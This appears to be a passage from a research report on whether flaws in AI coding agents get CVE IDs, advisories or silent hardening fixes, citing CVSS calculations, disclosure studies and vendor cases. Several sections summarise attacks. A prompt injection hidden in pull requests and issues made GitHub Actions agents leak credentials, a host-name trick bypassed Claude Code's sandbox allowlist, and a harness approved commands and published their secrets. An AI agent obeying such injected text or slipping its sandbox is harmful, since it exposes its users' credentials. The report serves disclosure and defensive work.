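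The pilot protects suppliers' right to decide more strictly than the general rules do. A participant must not assign an ID for a product whose supplier is a CNA. For example, if Anthropic joined and found a flaw in OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI refused to assign an ID, Anthropic couldn't use its role in the pilot to assign one. It would have to ask a Root or a CNA of last resort. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the participant can assign an ID after 72 hours unless another CNA has done so.

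Under the pilot, participants should also "not assign" an ID if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world security relevance. This instruction is probably aimed at AI tools that find an error in a rarely used function and then assume that a server exposes the function to the internet. The pilot suggests asking the model whether such a server is "guaranteed or even likely" to exist.

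The two conditions don't work in quite the same way. If a supplier has clearly said it doesn't support an arrangement, it may not have promised any boundary there. OpenClaw tells people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways, so an AI company that found one operator reading another's transcripts on a shared gateway would have good reason not to assign an ID. The condition about relevance is closer to a bug bar, because a flaw might matter to only a few installations and still cross a boundary the supplier promised to defend.

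Suppliers also decide which uses they support, and users sometimes ignore those limits. If thousands of companies let strangers share OpenClaw gateways, that setup would be unsupported but highly relevant. The instruction as written would still prevent an ID, because lack of support is enough by itself. A sensible participant would check how people use the software before relying on the supplier's documentation, and the pilot does tell participants to assess likely exposure.

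Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that is unsure should lean toward assigning an ID, whereas participants in the pilot are supposed to hold back in this case. The pilot supplements the general rules, and the CVE Board reaffirmed in August 2026 that the pilot operates within them. The easiest way to reconcile the two instructions is to treat an unrealistic installation as a clear reason to refuse, which leaves rule 4.4.3 for cases that remain doubtful. Under the pilot, any public disclosure that meets the program's criteria should still receive an ID regardless of severity, so participants can't use the instruction to hold back to dismiss flaws just because they are minor.

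The CVE Board also asked a small group to review scope, duplicate findings and credit. In other minutes, the Board described a proposed "dibs" protocol for disputes between CNAs over public flaws that have no ID yet, meant to allow quick assignments without duplicates.

### Why a severity score can't settle the question

A flaw's severity score does not determine whether it deserves a CVE ID. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. OpenClaw's maintainers gave the incomplete list in their gateway tool an 8.8, based on eight choices, each of which has a short code. The attack works over a network (AV:N), has low complexity (AC:L), and requires low privileges (PR:L) and no help from a user (UI:N). The harm stays within the same security authority (S:U) and is high for confidentiality, integrity and availability (C:H, I:H and A:H).

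For a flaw with S:U, version 3.1 of CVSS uses two formulas:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, the score is zero no matter how easy the attack is.

CVSS assigns a number to each choice. High impact is 0.56, network access is 0.85, low complexity is 0.77 and no user interaction is 0.85. The value for privileges is 0.62 if the attacker needs low privileges and 0.27 if the attacker needs high ones. For OpenClaw's flaw, the calculation is

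Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.873

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.835

The sum is about 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8. Changing only the privileges or the impact gives these results:

| Choices | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low privileges, high impact | 5.873 | 2.835 | 8.8 |
| High privileges, high impact | 5.873 | 1.235 | 7.2 |
| Low privileges, no impact | 0 | 2.835 | 0 |

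An engineer who treats the model as an untrusted principal can defend the 8.8 score. Someone who thinks the attacker must already have the operator's privileges might rate the privileges required as high and get 7.2, which CVSS still classes as high severity. On that view, though, the flaw gives the attacker nothing new, because the operator is already allowed to change any of these settings. The impact should therefore be zero, since scoring it 7.2 would mean counting permitted actions as harm.

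To prevent this mistake, the CVSS 3.1 specification instructs scorers to count only the increase in access or other harm that results from exploitation. A scorer therefore has to compare what the attacker could do before and after using the flaw. Deciding whether the flaw is a vulnerability consists mostly of making that comparison. The CVSS formula can't make it, because it only calculates a severity score for a flaw the scorer has already assumed is a vulnerability.

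The Claude Code records show that a severity score does not establish whether a reported flaw is a valid vulnerability. Tenable's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) still lists a score of 8.4 beside the explanation that the CNA rejected the record. The flaw that let one Windows user supply Claude Code settings to everyone else on the machine scored only 5.4, although it plainly crossed the boundary between users. A CNA that refused everything below 7 would have excluded that flaw and kept the record that VulnCheck withdrew.

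Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the CVE Program's forum that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, particularly when someone asks a model for a severity score without making it work through the scoring criteria. Having the model assess each criterion separately may give better results, but this still requires the project's trust model to establish which privileges the attacker starts with, and that information is often missing from the code being examined.

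### AI flaws in the CVE list

The CVE list contains fairly few records related to AI. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop, examined about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri built a multi-agent "actor-critic" system, in which one part proposes an answer and another criticizes it. The system sorted the records into three groups: flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial AI, which covers attacks on the models themselves. It then matched the adversarial records to categories published by NIST, the US standards agency.

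About 1.57% of the records (roughly 2,000) were relevant to AI. Traditional flaws in the AI supply chain made up 1.05% of all records (about 1,340), and adversarial AI made up 0.52% (about 670). Disclosures in the adversarial group had increased since 2024, though some of NIST's categories remained underrepresented.

The two-to-one ratio fits the CVE Program's view that most problems are in applications rather than models, but it may also reflect what CNAs are willing to catalog. A supplier that excludes jailbreaks will produce no records of them, even if researchers find many. The categories also don't separate agents from other software, so the study doesn't show how many of the 2,000 records concern software that can act with a user's privileges.

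The method relies on CVE descriptions, which can be very short and which an AI system may misread. Maugeri recommends more detailed records and future studies that use full advisories and more advanced models. The study ends in 2025, before the disputed Claude Code records and most of the Copilot and OpenClaw cases.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained language model to identify 312,868 security-related developer discussions about AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Fewer than 0.1% of them, or at most about 300, had CVE IDs.

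This suggests that the CVE list misses a lot, but CNAs did not necessarily refuse IDs for the other 99.9% of discussions. Many may be duplicate discussions of the same flaw, reports of ordinary bugs or questions about security, and in many cases probably nobody requested an ID. To measure refusals, researchers would need the requests that CNAs turned down and the reasons the CNAs gave.

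## How the label changes disclosure and repair

Suppose two suppliers sell nearly identical coding agents, and a researcher reports to both that their agent loads its memory file without checking who wrote it. One supplier labels the report a vulnerability and the other labels it hardening. Their engineers write the same ownership check, and both products are equally safe once users install the update. But users of the product whose update was labeled hardening may install it months later.

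### Two routes for one report

If the supplier calls the flaw a vulnerability, it keeps the report private while its engineers prepare the fix. The researcher accepts an embargo, a promise to say nothing publicly until an agreed date. On that date the supplier releases the fix with an advisory and a CVE ID, and credits the researcher. Many companies run scanners that compare their installed software with lists of known vulnerabilities. Once the new CVE is listed, those scanners flag every machine that still has an old version.

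The other supplier describes the missing check in a public issue or only merges a pull request. The release notes mention memory file ownership in one line, perhaps below cosmetic changes. Scanners don't flag the missing check because they have no record to match.

| | Labeled a vulnerability | Labeled hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | Only the researcher and the supplier know | Anyone who reads the project's issues can find out |
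| After the fix | Advisory, CVE ID and scanner alerts | A release note at most |
| Cost to users | They can't protect themselves during the embargo, and then have to update quickly | They may keep the old version without knowing the risk |
| Cost to the researcher | Weeks or months of silence | Often no credit or payment |
| Cost to maintainers | Private coordination, an advisory and questions from customers | Little beyond writing the fix |

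Maintainers are getting less time to fix privately reported flaws before details are published. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. For reports made from January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. The previous deadline was 90 days. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it. It also generally defers to maintainers on severity, so rating a flaw medium instead of high gives them 15 more days.

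Embargoes also protect users less than they once did. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so projects have to patch and release faster. A public hardening issue is one such clue. In the imaginary agent, publishing an issue about the log flaw would matter little, but with the memory file the supplier would be revealing an unpatched flaw to other users of the machine.

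Amazon Web Services (AWS) fixed one flaw as a vulnerability, but one of its own projects left a closely related weakness in place. According to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026), a logged-in remote user could send AWS's hosted AgentCore service a ready-made tool call, which the harness might run without invoking the model. AWS repaired the service and assigned CVE-2026-18830, with a severity score of 8.6, even though customers had nothing to install.

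The researchers say AgentCore's harness is built on Strands, an open-source project with a comparable shortcut in its code. In April, a public pull request warned about the shortcut and proposed removing it, but the project closed it on June 19 without merging it, and the shortcut was still there on August 5. It endangers only applications that let untrusted people submit structured messages or alter the stored conversation, so leaving the check to application developers is defensible. However, the CVE ID went to customers who didn't need to do anything, while the developers who might need to act had only the closed pull request.

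### The sandbox fix that users didn't hear about

Claude Code's sandbox sends network traffic through a filter that permits only the hosts on a user's allowlist. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported in 2026 that the filter could interpret a host name as a permitted site while the operating system used the same name to connect to a site the attacker chose. The flaw affected people who had used a wildcard to allow a whole family of addresses. Code running in the sandbox, perhaps because of a prompt injection, could then send out anything the sandbox could read, including credentials.

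This is an easy case under the earlier test. The user had written an explicit policy about where data could go, and a specific error let an attacker violate it. The dates below come from SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* and from Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, an article for The Register:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20, 2025 | Anthropic makes the sandbox generally available, with the flaw in it |
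| November 26, 2025 | Anthropic fixes a different sandbox flaw, CVE-2025-66479 |
| March 27, 2026 | Anthropic commits a fix for the host name flaw to a public repository |
| March 31, 2026 | Anthropic ships the fix in Claude Code 2.1.88 |
| April 3, 2026 | Guan reports the flaw, and Anthropic later closes the report as a duplicate |
| May 20, 2026 | Guan publishes the research |

Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the flaw before Guan's report arrived, and that anyone could view the commit. Guan accepts that timeline but complains that Anthropic published no CVE ID, advisory or release note for a flaw that had bypassed a limit users had set.

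Anthropic's reply explains why it closed the report but not why it told users nothing. Its spokesperson called the flaw a vulnerability, so the company seems to have agreed with Guan about the label but still handled the fix as if it were hardening. According to the security company Penligent, the public commit mentioned blocking a bypass of the allowlist, so an attacker who read the repository could learn more about the flaw than a customer who read the release notes.

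Without an advisory, there is no agreed fixed version. Anthropic says the flaw was fixed in 2.1.88, while Guan says it lasted until 2.1.90. A company that had standardized on 2.1.89 would have to study the code to find out who was right.

An advisory also gives users a reason to replace their keys or check their network records, which a silent update does not. A user who installed the fix on March 31 was safe from then on, but the filter had been faulty for more than five months, and credentials might already have leaked. Guan advises anyone who ran the affected configuration on a machine with credentials to treat that period as a potential leak.

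Guan told Lyons that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users of a broken sandbox think they are protected. This is too strong as a general rule, because the sandbox still restricted access to files, and its filter still worked for users who had listed exact addresses. But people do give an agent more freedom when they believe it is confined, and they can't correct that belief unless the supplier tells them it was wrong.

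The earlier flaw, CVE-2025-66479, did get an ID, but most users probably never saw it. The sandbox had allowed all outgoing traffic when instructed to block it all. Anthropic assigned the ID to sandbox-runtime, the library that contained the error, and refused Guan's request for another one for Claude Code because "the root cause is in the library". That is a sound reason not to give one error two IDs, but it doesn't justify failing to warn Claude Code's users, many of whom wouldn't know they had the library. An advisory for Claude Code could have cited the existing ID.

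### Small bounties and no advisories

Guan also studied agents that run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automating jobs such as builds and code reviews. These agents hold the project's credentials while reading pull requests and issues, which strangers can often write. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how an outsider's text could make three of these agents reveal those credentials. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University helped test the Google and GitHub agents.

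| Agent | What the outsider could get | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Blocked one program and changed the documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Gemini API key, posted in a public issue | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Several GitHub tokens | Closed the report, then reopened it | $500 |

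When Lyons (2026) reported the findings in April in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory. Guan told her that some users had pinned their setup to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that scanners won't flag a flaw that has no CVE ID, and that security teams have nothing to track without an advisory.

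Only some projects with these agents were exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by an outsider's pull request from a fork, although some maintainers override this. The Copilot attack also required someone at the project to assign the outsider's issue to the agent, but the instructions were invisible on the page that person would normally read.

Anthropic answered that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". If users had known this from the start, the company could have argued that reviewing a stranger's pull request was an unsupported use. But Anthropic also rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody needed an advisory. After Guan's report, it updated the documentation to tell people to use the tool only on trusted pull requests and to require approval for all outside contributors. This is good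 advice for new users, but people who installed the tool a year ago have little reason to reread the documentation, and an advisory could have brought them the same advice.

GitHub's case is more complicated because it had built three protections around Copilot Agent. One hid credentials from the agent's shell, another searched its changes for secrets, and a firewall limited its network access. Bypassing any one of these might only be a hardening finding. Guan bypassed all three, and an outsider got the project's tokens, the harm they were meant to prevent. GitHub first said this was a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, and later called it a "previously identified architectural limitation". If GitHub already knew about the limitation, that seems like a reason to have warned users sooner.

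A supplier can also fix a flaw without announcing it because its threat model excludes the attack, as Anomaly did with its coding agent OpenCode. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026), Pillar Security found that a malicious remote MCP server could run code on a developer's Windows machine while the developer was logging in to the server. Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. It fixed the flaw anyway in version 1.18.33, on September 28, without a CVE ID or an advisory.

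The exclusion makes sense for a local MCP server, which already runs code on the developer's machine. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, so gaining control of the developer's machine is a large step. Pillar rated the flaw 9.8 and found that it affected all versions from 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Pillar also said that the most visible part of the fix, a new check on web addresses, would not have stopped the attack by itself. The crucial change, according to Pillar, was an update to one of OpenCode's dependencies. A team that maintained its own copy of OpenCode could easily have copied the wrong change, since no advisory explained which one mattered.

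### What vendors invite researchers to report

A researcher can use the private route only if the supplier has one. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study for the USENIX Security 2026 conference, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from lists by the research firm Gartner. They found 168 documents by searching bug bounty platforms, company websites and security.txt files, a standard place to publish security contacts.

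The results for the 264 vendors were:

- 40% ran a bug bounty program, which pays for valid reports.
- 16% accepted reports under a published policy but did not pay.
- 8% gave only a contact address or a similar channel.
- 36% had no way to report a flaw that the researchers could find.

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages to check the method, and they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

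They also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of finding:

| Kind of finding | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Unauthorized actions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

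Vendors were more willing to accept a finding when the policy described it by its effect, such as access to another customer's data, than when the policy named a technique or a kind of bad output. A researcher who has used prompt injection to read someone's files should therefore probably mention the file access in the report's title instead of the injection.

The vendors' reasons for exclusions vary in quality. Eight required a demonstrable impact, which is close to asking what the attacker gained. Seven said they expected the behavior from a model, but this is persuasive only if users expect it too. Five excluded findings that researchers can't reproduce consistently, and four accepted the risk as low. Two said they couldn't patch the problem. An advisory is awkward to write without a fixed version to name, but users may need the warning more when there is no patch.

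The figures describe vendors' policies, not how vendors handled actual reports. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of such a flaw, as Cursor has. The longitudinal part of the study found 205 AI-related policy changes since 2018, but it stops in August 2025, when vendors were revising their policies quickly.

A vendor's policy of welcoming AI reports also doesn't guarantee that it will tell users about a flaw. Piao and colleagues placed Anthropic and Google among the nine vendors that most actively supported AI reports. Both later paid Guan for the GitHub Actions findings but published no advisory. Researchers could compare vendors better by counting the paid reports that led to a public notice, but vendors would have to release those numbers.

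### When too many reports are called vulnerabilities

A cautious supplier could avoid these problems by calling every plausible report a vulnerability, but that would create more advisories and alerts for people to process. Participants in the CVE Program's July 2026 forum described existing difficulties with handling reports. Ken Williams of Broadcom said companies find flaws themselves and then receive reports of the same flaws from outsiders months later, much as Anthropic says happened with Guan's report. Stig Palmquist, who spoke about open-source maintainers, said machine-written reports can be so long that a genuine finding is hard to assess. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described reports that cite files and functions the project doesn't have.

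Several participants said obviously bad reports are becoming rarer, but newer ones can look professional and still be wrong, which makes them slower to reject. Teams reported burnout, backlogs and delays in publishing CVE records, so receiving many weak reports also slows the warnings that users need.

The organizers treated the survey as a trial, and forum attendees were probably more worried than average. Some participants said reports had improved, and others had noticed no meaningful change. Many also found AI useful for drafting records and reproducing flaws. Still, the complaints came from people with direct experience of the problem, since 49% of participants worked on receiving or validating reports.

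Engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it, so Chris Nims of Capital One favors skipping the debate and fixing it. About 80% of the AI-written fixes Nims discussed needed no changes by a person, although people still reviewed them. Fixing flaws without debate works well for a bank that updates its own systems continuously. The maker of a coding agent can do the same, but still has to decide what to tell people who run old versions.

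Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the CVEs published in those six months. The ratio had been 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). It fell because the number of CVEs grew by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of exploited ones grew by 10%.

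The ratio is not the probability that attackers will use a particular new flaw, because some of the 495 were older flaws that attackers had only recently begun to use, and attackers may yet use many of the flaws published in 2026. Garrity also counted only vulnerabilities with CVE IDs, so these figures would not have included the Claude Code host name flaw even if somebody had used it to steal data. A low rate of known exploitation therefore can't justify leaving flaws out of the catalog.

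The median time from publication of a CVE to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Most users who updated within a month of an alert would therefore have done so before attackers exploited the flaw. But for 23% of the exploited flaws, the evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier. An alert came too late to prevent those first attacks, though it could still prompt people to search for an intruder.

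Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI than other flaws. Garrity counted 1,061 such flaws, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. However, 28 of the 495 exploited flaws were in AI products, including agents and tools for building agents. These products often hold credentials for other systems, so maintainers of agent software shouldn't assume that attackers will overlook it.

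These numbers are a better reason to sort alerts by urgency than to publish fewer of them. CISA now recommends patching within as little as three days when there is evidence such as active exploitation, public exposure or high technical impact. A company can apply that rule even if the list of vulnerabilities is too long, but only to flaws that are on the list.

### Courses between an alert and silence

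A supplier can choose something between the full vulnerability process and a vague release note, as Google did with the Gemini CLI flaw that made unattended runs trust a stranger's settings. Its advisory, which OSV published on April 24, 2026, described an update "to harden workspace trust". The maximum severity score appeared beside that description, so few readers would have mistaken the update for routine maintenance.

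The CVE record appeared two months later, on June 24, according to *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a listing by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. In the meantime, tools that read OSV could have warned users, but tools that relied only on CVE records could not. INCIBE lists a score of 7.8 under version 3 of the scoring system, while the advisory had given 10.0, so a company that reserves its fastest updates for critical flaws might have treated the same problem less urgently. An advisory without a CVE ID is far better than no advisory, but a supplier that expects to assign an ID should do so when it publishes the advisory.

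Guan similarly told Lyons that it can be reasonable to issue CVEs or not to, "but the advisory is a must".

A real hardening change usually doesn't warrant an advisory, but the release note can still name the affected versions. The supplier of the imaginary agent could write that versions before 3.2 keep the log where any of the user's programs can change it, and that companies relying on the log for investigations should update. Scanners wouldn't flag the older versions, but an administrator who searched for the problem would find the note. The note would be of little help to attackers because it describes a limitation, not a method of attack. Some coding agents have several releases a week, so such notes would need their own heading or they would be easy to miss among the new features.

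A supplier may also have to change the label later. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on their own repositories. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged describes how a harness could approve a command because it looked safe, then publish its output by default. Neither step was wrong by itself, but together they gave the project's secrets to an outsider. An engineer who saw only the publishing step could fairly have called a change to it hardening.

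Anthropic fixed and paid for each of Meged's findings over several rounds. Meged praised the fixes but said that each one showed where the boundary had moved and therefore where to look next. By the last round, an attacker could extract the secrets without any connection to the attacker's server. In Meged's view, paying for one bypass at a time implies that the problem is closed each time, while Google admitted through the phrase "Update to the Trust Model" that the design itself had to change. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic issued multiple patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316.

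A late ID can still help people who stopped updating partway through such a series, as long as the record covers the versions that fixed only some of the holes. Maintainers can make that easier by noting the first affected and first fixed version whenever they merge a hardening change. This takes a minute at the time of the merge but may take a day a year later.
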